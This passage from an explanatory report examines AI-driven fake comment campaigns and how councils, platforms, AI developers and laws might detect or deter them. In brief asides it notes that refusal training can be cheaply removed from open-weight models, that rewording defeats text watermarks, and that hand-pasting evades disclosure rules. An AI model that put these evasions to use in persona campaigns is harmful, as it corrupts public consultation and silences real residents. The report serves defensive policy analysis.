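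Those mistakes were not spread evenly across the groups. The meaning-based detector flagged 27% of the channels aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the eight Israeli ones. In a test during the Iran–Israel war, a detector that looks for similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels. The groups are small, but the errors seem to affect channels that relay the same news sources, whichever side they take.

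Other traces may last longer. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest examining an account's history, its changing position in the network, and who influences whom. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, as the operators became better organised, their ties to one another became denser and more reciprocal. According to *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, network ties will probably be hard for an LLM to fake, although that study imitated LLM attackers without using an LLM. A patient operator can also build up an account's history before the campaign begins.

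He and colleagues point out that accounts may be coordinated even when each one's behaviour looks normal, so it makes more sense to combine several weak traces than to rely on one. Platforms can do this more easily because they can see logins and internet addresses. The British health department used similar records to catch the vaping bots, but researchers who see only public posts usually can't do the same.

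Similarity in meaning may also become a weaker clue if more real people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis repeated some tests in a simulated Telegram where one LLM wrote for all the ordinary channels, and every detector failed. The ordinary channels' posts were about 40 times more alike than those of real channels, so the whole network resembled a campaign. Real users have different opinions and use different models, so the effect should be smaller outside a simulation.

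### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 1% of a million accounts are fake, and a detector correctly classifies 95% of the fake accounts and 95% of the real ones. It will flag 9,500 of the 10,000 fake accounts, but also 49,500 of the 990,000 real ones. Only about 16% of the 59,000 flagged accounts will be fake.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
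| Real people | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 59,000 | 941,000 | 1,000,000 |

Even with the same detector, the share of flags that are right depends on how common fakes are. If half the accounts were fake, 95% of flags would be right. Test collections often contain about as many bots as people, so accuracy figures from them are a poor guide to how many flags would be right on a real platform.

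When only 1% of accounts are fake, 90% of the detector's flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one real person in a thousand. A second test can also help. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 78% of the accounts flagged by both would be fake. Two detectors that both tend to flag formal English would make many of the same mistakes, so the second would add much less.

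The same errors distort estimates of how many fakes there are. In the example, the detector flags 5.9% of accounts although only 1% are fake. An analyst who knows the error rates can correct this by subtracting the 5% false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two flagging rates (95% of fakes and 5% of real people):

(5.9 − 5) / (95 − 5) = 1%

A small error in the detector's assumed false-positive rate can badly distort the corrected estimate. If the detector flags 6% of real people but the analyst assumes 5%, the corrected estimate is 2.1%, more than double the true figure. Published bot percentages, such as those for the Cracker Barrel dispute, are therefore hard to interpret without reliable error rates for the specific posts analyzed.

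### Real movements look coordinated too

Grassroots campaigns are often coordinated. Organisers write a template and send it to all their supporters on the same morning, because a decision is due and they want officials to notice. A shared template, like the one in the gun-form docket, therefore doesn't show whether the senders are real.

The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found in one day of tweets about the 2018 American midterms was 404 accounts calling for stricter gun laws. They had posted through an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at the president when someone died from gun violence. The method correctly found that the accounts shared a source, but the hashtags can't show whether real people had chosen to let the app post for them, which determines whether the accounts were deceptive. Share buttons on news websites cause a similar problem because strangers who use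 them post the same words.

Sudden bursts of messages are just as ambiguous. On the first day of the Iran–Israel war in June 2025, the Telegram channels in Antonakaki and Ioannidis's data posted about ten times as many messages about the conflict as they did on a typical day that summer. Across the summer, a tenth of all forwards came within about two minutes of the original post. A test based on speed alone would have flagged much of the ordinary news traffic as possible manipulation.

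A successful campaign also makes its real supporters look suspicious. In the simulated Telegram, some ordinary channels restated the campaign's claims, and the meaning-based detector flagged many of them as well. A resident persuaded by a fake neighbour may repeat the neighbour's argument almost exactly, but is still a real person expressing an opinion. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to make real and fake support harder to tell apart by training swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of real mobilisation.

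### Asking the supposed supporters

An official who finds a suspicious cluster still needs to know whether the people in it exist and agreed to take part. The most direct way to find out is to contact a random sample of them.

A small sample is enough to detect forgery on a meaningful scale. If 5% of letters are unauthorised, a random sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Estimating the unauthorised share to within five percentage points takes a sample of about 400. The sample sizes needed are nearly the same for 20,000 letters as for two million.

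The response rate usually matters more than the sample size. If a council contacts 400 people and 320 answer, 32 of whom deny writing, then between 8% and 28% of the sampled letters are unauthorised, depending on how many of the 80 who didn't answer would also have denied it. If it contacts 4,000 people and only 200 answer, with 20 denials, the share of denials among those who answered is still 10%, but the possible range widens to between 0.5% and 95.5%. The South Coast follow-up had the same problem. A council with little money would do better to pursue 100 people by phone, post and home visit than to send 4,000 emails.

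A council that contacts residents to check their letters should get their contact details from an independent source, such as the electoral roll, because an operator who invented a resident and an email address can also have an LLM answer the council's email. It also helps to ask who suggested writing and whether anyone paid for the letter, because a real resident may have willingly signed it without knowing much about the subject.

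Checking names against a register doesn't depend on anyone replying. A computer can check every letter, or a clerk can check a random 400 by hand. But some honest people will fail because they have moved or never registered, so the council must first learn how often known residents match. Suppose 90% of real residents' details match, compared with 5% of invented ones. If 60% of the letters match, about 65% probably name real residents. The check can't detect forgeries in real people's names, like those the San Francisco Chronicle found, because those names match.

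A survey of randomly chosen residents instead measures what the public thinks. About 1,000 answers give a margin of error of three points if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Without that assumption, 75% support among respondents proves that most residents support a plan only if more than two-thirds of the sample answered. Most polls have much lower response rates, so pollsters adjust the results to match the population on traits such as age and education, and hope that this removes most of the bias.

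A survey that contradicts the letters doesn't prove they are fake. A small minority with strong views can write most of the letters about a plan that nearly everyone else mildly supports. A survey also can't confirm how many people wrote. Even if all 20,000 South Coast emails had been genuine, a survey of 1,000 residents would have found only about one sender.

| Check | What it can show | Sample needed | Response needed |
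|---|---|---|---|
| Contact the named senders | Whether they exist and agreed | 60 to detect forgery of 5% or more, 400 to measure it within five points | Nearly complete, since 80% still leaves a 20-point range |
| Compare names with a register | Whether such people are on record | Every letter, or 400 by hand | None, but the council must know how often real residents match |
| Survey random residents | What the public thinks | 1,000 for a three-point margin | High, or good reason to think that people who don't answer hold similar views |

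Coordination detection can make the first check more useful by showing where to look. An agency could contact 200 random senders from a suspicious cluster and 200 from the rest of the docket. Suppose half of each group replies, and 30 people from the cluster deny sending their letter, compared with two from the rest. Forgetfulness is unlikely to explain that gap, because it should affect both groups about equally. If nearly everyone who replies from the cluster confirms their letter, the agency has probably found an organised campaign by real people, and should count them as real people.

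## What would make these campaigns harder, and at what cost?

An operator who wants to fake 300 residents needs 300 identities and 300 messages, and LLMs have made the messages almost free. Institutions can make false identities harder to use or give less weight to the number of messages, and platforms and AI developers can shut down the accounts used to run these campaigns. All of these remedies also require some honest people to spend money, give up privacy or do extra work.

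### Raising the price of an identity

Many platforms make fake accounts slightly more expensive by asking new users for a phone number. In *Mapping the Online Manipulation Economy* (2025), Anton Dek and colleagues tracked what sellers charge to get a fake account past this check. The average was about $4.93 in Japan, 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in Britain. Three hundred accounts would cost about $1,480 with Japanese numbers and $30 with British ones. The gap suggests that stricter rules on SIM cards can raise the price substantially, but even the Japanese price wouldn't stop a company trying to defeat an expensive regulation.

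Schroeder and colleagues suggest symbolic subscription fees to deter botnets. If the FCC had charged $1 per comment in the net neutrality consultation, the student in California would have needed $7.7 million, and the broadband campaign's costs would have roughly tripled. But the same fee adds only $300 to the cost of faking 300 residents. Public bodies would also be charging people to comment, and a dollar is more likely to deter a mildly worried resident than a lobbyist's client.

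The South Coast air district is considering human verification for every submission, according to Planning Magazine. Websites usually do this with a CAPTCHA, a small puzzle designed to be hard for software. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Andrew Searles and colleagues found that bots generally solved these puzzles faster and more accurately than people did. A CAPTCHA also can't show whether the person named on a letter agreed to send it. Specialists who spoke to Planning Magazine suggested lighter checks, such as asking for a ZIP code or whether the respondent cycles. These questions take residents very little effort, but an LLM can easily make up answers, including a valid ZIP code.

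A council could instead post a code to every home and accept only comments that include one. This would block most comments from invented residents, because the campaign would have no codes for them. It would also cost the council money and shut out people with no fixed address.

South Korea tried a much stricter rule in 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The regulator's early figures showed the share of abusive comments falling by less than one percentage point. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two Korean sites, and the following year the Constitutional Court struck the law down. The law targeted abuse, so its results are only indirect evidence of how identity checks would affect fake crowds. The theft does show the risk of keeping large stores of identity data.

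### Proving that someone is a distinct person

A personhood credential is meant to avoid such stores. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood Credentials*, describe it as a digital credential that lets people show a website that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer gives each person only one, and websites can't use it to follow that person from one site to another. The paper allows several designs, one of which could work like this in a consultation:

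1. A resident visits an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that they exist and don't already have a credential.
2. The resident's phone creates a secret number and a matching public one. The issuer adds the public number to a list, and the secret number never leaves the phone.
3. When the resident comments, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a mathematical proof that the phone holds the secret for some entry on the list, and it doesn't reveal which entry.
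4. The phone also sends a tag, which it calculates from the secret and the name of the consultation:

tag = F(secret, consultation)

F always gives the same tag for the same inputs, but nobody can work out the secret from the tag. If the resident comments twice, the council sees the same tag twice and counts one person. The same phone produces an unrelated tag in another consultation. Even if the issuer and the council compared their records, they couldn't tell which resident had written which comment.

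This fits Douceur's conclusion that only a trusted authority can stop one party from posing as many, although here the authority doesn't need to know what anyone says. The limit is looser with several issuers, because a person with credentials from five of them could count as five people.

Some real people would not get a credential. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of people online have no identification, and that biometric checks raise privacy risks. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gives people a credential after scanning their eyes, and regulators in Spain and Kenya have ordered it to stop collecting scans. People also lose the phones that hold their credentials. If the issuer replaces credentials freely, a resident can falsely claim a loss and comment again with a new secret, but if it is slow to replace them, an honest resident may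 miss the deadline for comments.

The anonymity is also less complete in practice than in the mathematics. A council can still see a commenter's internet address unless it chooses not to record it, and the writing may identify them. A local consultation would also need proof of residence, which in a village with 40 adults greatly narrows down who the commenter could be. Adler and colleagues also worry about the power of issuers, since a government that controls the only credential could refuse one to a dissident.

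### Selling or lending a credential

Cryptography can verify that a credential belongs to a real person, but not that this person wrote the comment. In 2023, people were reportedly selling World credentials for about $30 or less, and the company behind the system said hundreds of accounts were affected. In South Korea, a blogger known as Druking used software to inflate the "likes" on news comments through hundreds of accounts, many of them lent by members of his online group, in a case that came to light in 2018.

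Suppose a credential costs $20 to rent. Matching the broadband campaign's 8.5 million fake comments would then cost $170 million, about 40 times what that campaign spent. Faking 300 residents would cost only $6,000, which a property developer might be willing to pay. Credentials would therefore protect national consultations better than local ones.

Issuers could require a fingerprint each time someone uses a credential, but a paid accomplice can supply one. A ban on lending credentials would also stop people from delegating them to AI agents. Adler and colleagues want to allow this delegation because it would show websites that an agent acts for somebody accountable. A disabled resident might rely on such an agent to file a comment. The system can't easily distinguish that resident from someone who has rented their credential to a lobbyist.

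### Making volume worth less

An agency can also make inflated comment counts less useful by judging comments on their arguments. US federal agencies already have to do this, and an elected board could do the same by publishing the arguments it received and its answers, without totals. The strongest objection is that this favours people who are skilled at formal argument. A pensioner who writes only "I can't afford this" has told the board something important, and it matters how many other pensioners are in the same position.

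The 2021 recommendation from ACUS was mainly about keeping the record usable. It advised agencies to:

- group duplicates with software and, if they post only one example, explain how they chose it;
- consider a check that commenters are human;
- let people whose names someone has misused find the comment and ask for its removal, even after the deadline;
- state in the final rule whether they relied on any comment they knew to be computer-generated or falsely attributed.

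Agencies don't have to follow this advice, and some of it is out of date because software that finds duplicates can miss letters that an LLM has reworded. The advice on misused names is still more useful. In the South Coast case, California Environmental Voters, a group that supported the heater rules, announced a tool built from public records that lets people search for comments submitted in their own names. Searching takes residents almost no effort, but it can't uncover invented people, because no real person exists to check the name. It also requires somebody to publish the names of everyone who commented.

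ACUS has returned to the subject with a project on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including with AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). Its full membership won't consider the results until December 2027 or June 2028. Skerry, in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, opposes using AI for this work, partly because agencies might engage less with comments that a machine has read for them. If agencies use it anyway, a court may want to know how staff instructed the tool and checked its output. Still, an agency with 100,000 differently worded letters may have little choice but to use AI.

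### Asking people who didn't volunteer

Random-sample surveys and citizens' panels remove the operator's main advantage because nobody can volunteer for them. A panel also gives its members time to hear evidence. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, whose 99 members were chosen to reflect the population, recommended liberalising the country's abortion law. A year later, 66% of voters backed repeal of the constitutional ban. The panel was broadly in line with public opinion, though the vote doesn't prove that it represented the public on every detail.

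Panels have their own selection problems. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered. The organisers chose 110 of them, balancing the group by traits such as age, education and concern about the climate, but more than 94% of households had not volunteered. The project cost around £520,000, which is far too much for a typical planning dispute. Recruiters can also cheat. In 2018, the Irish assembly discovered that seven replacement members had joined through a recruiter's personal contacts.

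A board can't call a panel for every item on its agenda, so it might save stronger checks for unusual cases. If a body that normally gets ten comments suddenly gets 20,000, it could postpone the vote for two weeks and contact a random sample of the senders. Stock exchanges pause trading after sharp price falls for a similar reason. However, there seems to be no evidence on whether pauses work in consultations.

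The drawback is that an operator can fake a surge to get the delay. Opponents of the South Coast rules would probably have welcomed a delay. A fixed limit on the length and number of pauses would reduce this problem. The board could also continue its other work, such as drafting the rule, while staff make their calls.

### What platforms can do

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to search continuously for coordination, with public audits of the process. Platforms would also promptly disclose when they flag an account and provide a way to correct mistakes. The researchers also propose optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let users hide them. Wrong labels would affect real users, and a swarm could manipulate the shields by reporting its opponents.

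Platforms have a financial reason to do less than they could, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. In a test described in *Falling Behind* (2019), published by a NATO-accredited research centre, Sebastian Bay and Rolf Fredheim spent €300 on about 54,000 fake comments, likes, views and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, about four-fifths were still online. They also reported a sample of the accounts responsible, and 95% were still active after three weeks. Platforms may have improved since then, but repeating the test is still a good way to check without relying on the platforms' own figures.

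Schroeder and colleagues therefore want to make these campaigns less profitable. Platforms would pay nothing for content that a swarm has spread, discount fake engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Regulators could enforce this by having non-compliant platforms removed from app stores or advertising markets. This should work best against people who run fake accounts for money, and less well against governments or lobbyists, who don't need the advertising revenue. People could also abuse the rule by buying fake likes for a rival's posts to get the rival demonetised.

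Better access to data would help outsiders check a platform's work. Under the EU Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data and partly because its paid "verified" badge misled users about who had been checked. Verified accounts can also help these campaigns if anyone can buy the badge, because it makes a fake persona look more credible.

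The proposed AI Influence Observatory would connect universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. They would agree on standards of evidence, combine technical data with journalism and whistleblowers' reports, and publish verified incident reports that regulators could use. The observatory would help with campaigns that cross platforms, but it would need companies to share data and governments to tolerate its work. Stanford University wound down much of its Internet Observatory's work in 2024, after investigations by Republicans in Congress and lawsuits.

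### What AI developers can do, and why open-weight models limit it

AI developers can look for customers who each ask for hundreds of personas, ban their accounts, and share what they learn with platforms. Threat reports from OpenAI and Anthropic document operations disrupted this way. Banned operators can open another account or switch suppliers, so bans mostly delay them.

Account bans work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. If an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, there is no account to ban, and the developer can't recall the files. Operators can also undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *BadLlama* (Pranav Gade and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this to one of Meta's models for less than $200.

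Restrictions on future model releases wouldn't affect copies people already have, and short political messages don't require the newest model. The restrictions would also hurt researchers who need to inspect models and small organisations that can't send private data to a large company. Developers' measures are therefore most useful against operators who want the best models or can't run their own. Messages from other operators have to be checked where they arrive.

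### What the law covers in December 2026

No single law covers the whole problem. The table shows how the main laws treat an AI-drafted letter that its signer approved, a letter in a real person's name without their consent, and an invented persona.

| Law | Approved AI-drafted letter | Letter without consent | Invented persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Not restricted | Covered only if it appears on a platform | The largest platforms must reduce the risk of manipulation |
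| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI provider must mark the text, but a private citizen needn't disclose AI help | Same marking, with no rule on consent | AI must identify itself if it interacts directly with people |
| US rule on fake reviews | Honest reviews allowed, letters to officials not covered | Banned for reviews | Banned for reviews |
| California's bot disclosure law | Not covered | Covered only if a bot is used to influence a sale or an election | Covered only if a bot is used to influence a sale or an election |
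| California's SB 1159, from January 2027 | Allowed at an ordinary volume | Banned if AI is used to misrepresent the sender | Banned if AI is used to misrepresent the sender |

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce risks from inauthentic or automated use of their services. It doesn't require anyone to prove that a post is false. But an agency's inbox is not a platform, so the Act wouldn't have applied to anything like the South Coast emails.

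The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), developers must design AI agents to disclose that they are AI and for whom they act whenever they are likely to deal with people. The guidelines, which are not binding, explicitly include AI bots on social media but exclude simple scripts, such as the one that probably ticked the boxes in the British vaping consultation. They also exclude AI text that a human sends on, so an operator could avoid this duty by pasting each message by hand.

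Anyone who builds an agent and puts it into service counts as its provider. If a covert operator builds one from an open-weight model, the duty to disclose probably falls on that operator, who has the least reason to comply.

Providers have a separate duty to mark AI-generated text so that machines can detect it. The EU gave systems already on the market more time, and Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, reports that this grace period ended on 2 December. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text.

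One published method marks a model's text by making the model slightly prefer certain words, chosen with a secret key. Suppose these favoured words make up half of ordinary text and 70% of marked text. Only about one in 25,000 ordinary 100-word texts would contain at least 70 favoured words by chance, but about one in 17 ordinary 20-word comments would contain at least 14, so short comments are hard to classify. Rewording the text with another model can also remove the mark.

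The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on fake reviews, in force since October 2024, comes closer to addressing the problem. It bans businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, whether or not AI wrote them. It also bans buying or selling fake followers and views for commercial purposes, with penalties of more than $50,000 per violation. But the rule covers only commerce, as do disclosure laws in Maine and Utah.

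California's bot law has a similar gap. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) explains that the law bans people from using a bot to deceive others about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. A comment on furnace rules does neither, so the law doesn't cover it. A separate California law against online impersonation may cover a letter sent in a real person's name, but only if the sender meant to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud someone, and it doesn't cover letters sent in the names of invented people.

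Christopher Cabaldon's SB 1159, which the governor signed on 30 September, closes part of that gap. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), prohibits knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person submitted information to a government agency. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) lists final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate.

The new ban applies only if the sender used AI. CiviClick says it used none in the South Coast campaign, and if that is true, the law wouldn't have covered those emails even if every one had been forged. A ban on using false names, with or without AI, would be simpler and cover more. The section also sets no penalty of its own. The law lets agencies use a detection tool required by another California law, but the committee describes that tool as covering audio, images and video, and most public comments are text.

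### Who else the barriers stop

A strict rule against exaggerating one's numbers could catch individual campaigners as well as botnets. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets she had written against a school tax in Ohio. Some were signed "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" instead of with her name, and officials fined her $100 for the omission. The US Supreme Court ruled in her favour in 1995, holding that the First Amendment protects anonymous political leaflets.

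Two campaign groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, objected to SB 1159. Californians can speak at local meetings under an alias, and officials can't easily tell whether a human wrote a comment without questioning the sender. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare someone to be an AI and ignore them. The bill's supporters, including many cities and counties, answered that automated messages would drown out real residents and use up staff time.

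Barriers can also distort the result. Suppose 400 tenants write to a council in favour of a new bus route and 600 homeowners write against it, so 40% of the letters are supportive. An operator adds 300 fake objections, and support falls to 31%. The council then introduces an identity check that blocks every fake but also deters half the tenants and a tenth of the homeowners. Support among the remaining letters is 27%, so the check has distorted the result slightly more than the fraud did. Before adopting a check, a council should find out who would fail to complete it.

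A ban on AI help would exclude people too. The Assembly committee noted that AI can help people draft comments and prepare testimony, and may be especially valuable to people with disabilities. Large companies have always been able to hire someone to write for them. Skerry opposes bots that file fraudulent comments but accepts AI help with writing and editing. However, Skerry advises campaigners to avoid AI vendors that help generate comments until more is known about them.

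The committee also describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications and writes objections for people who live nearby. Its founders had spent hundreds of hours opposing plans for a building near their home. Critics fear that it will overwhelm planning departments, and California's legislature cited such services as evidence that automated engagement is a threat. But residents who use it to express their own objections are real people, so their agreement is not synthetic. Their letters may still create a serious workload, which is a reason to give planners more staff or better software.

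SB 1159 tries to protect such people by allowing AI help if the volume and frequency of their messages are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". That phrase leaves officials to decide what counts as ordinary. A journalist who uses AI to send the same records request to 400 agencies is not an ordinary participant, and the First Amendment Coalition feared that the bill would deter this kind of research. Before discarding a message it doubts, an agency could ask the sender to confirm it by phone or in person.
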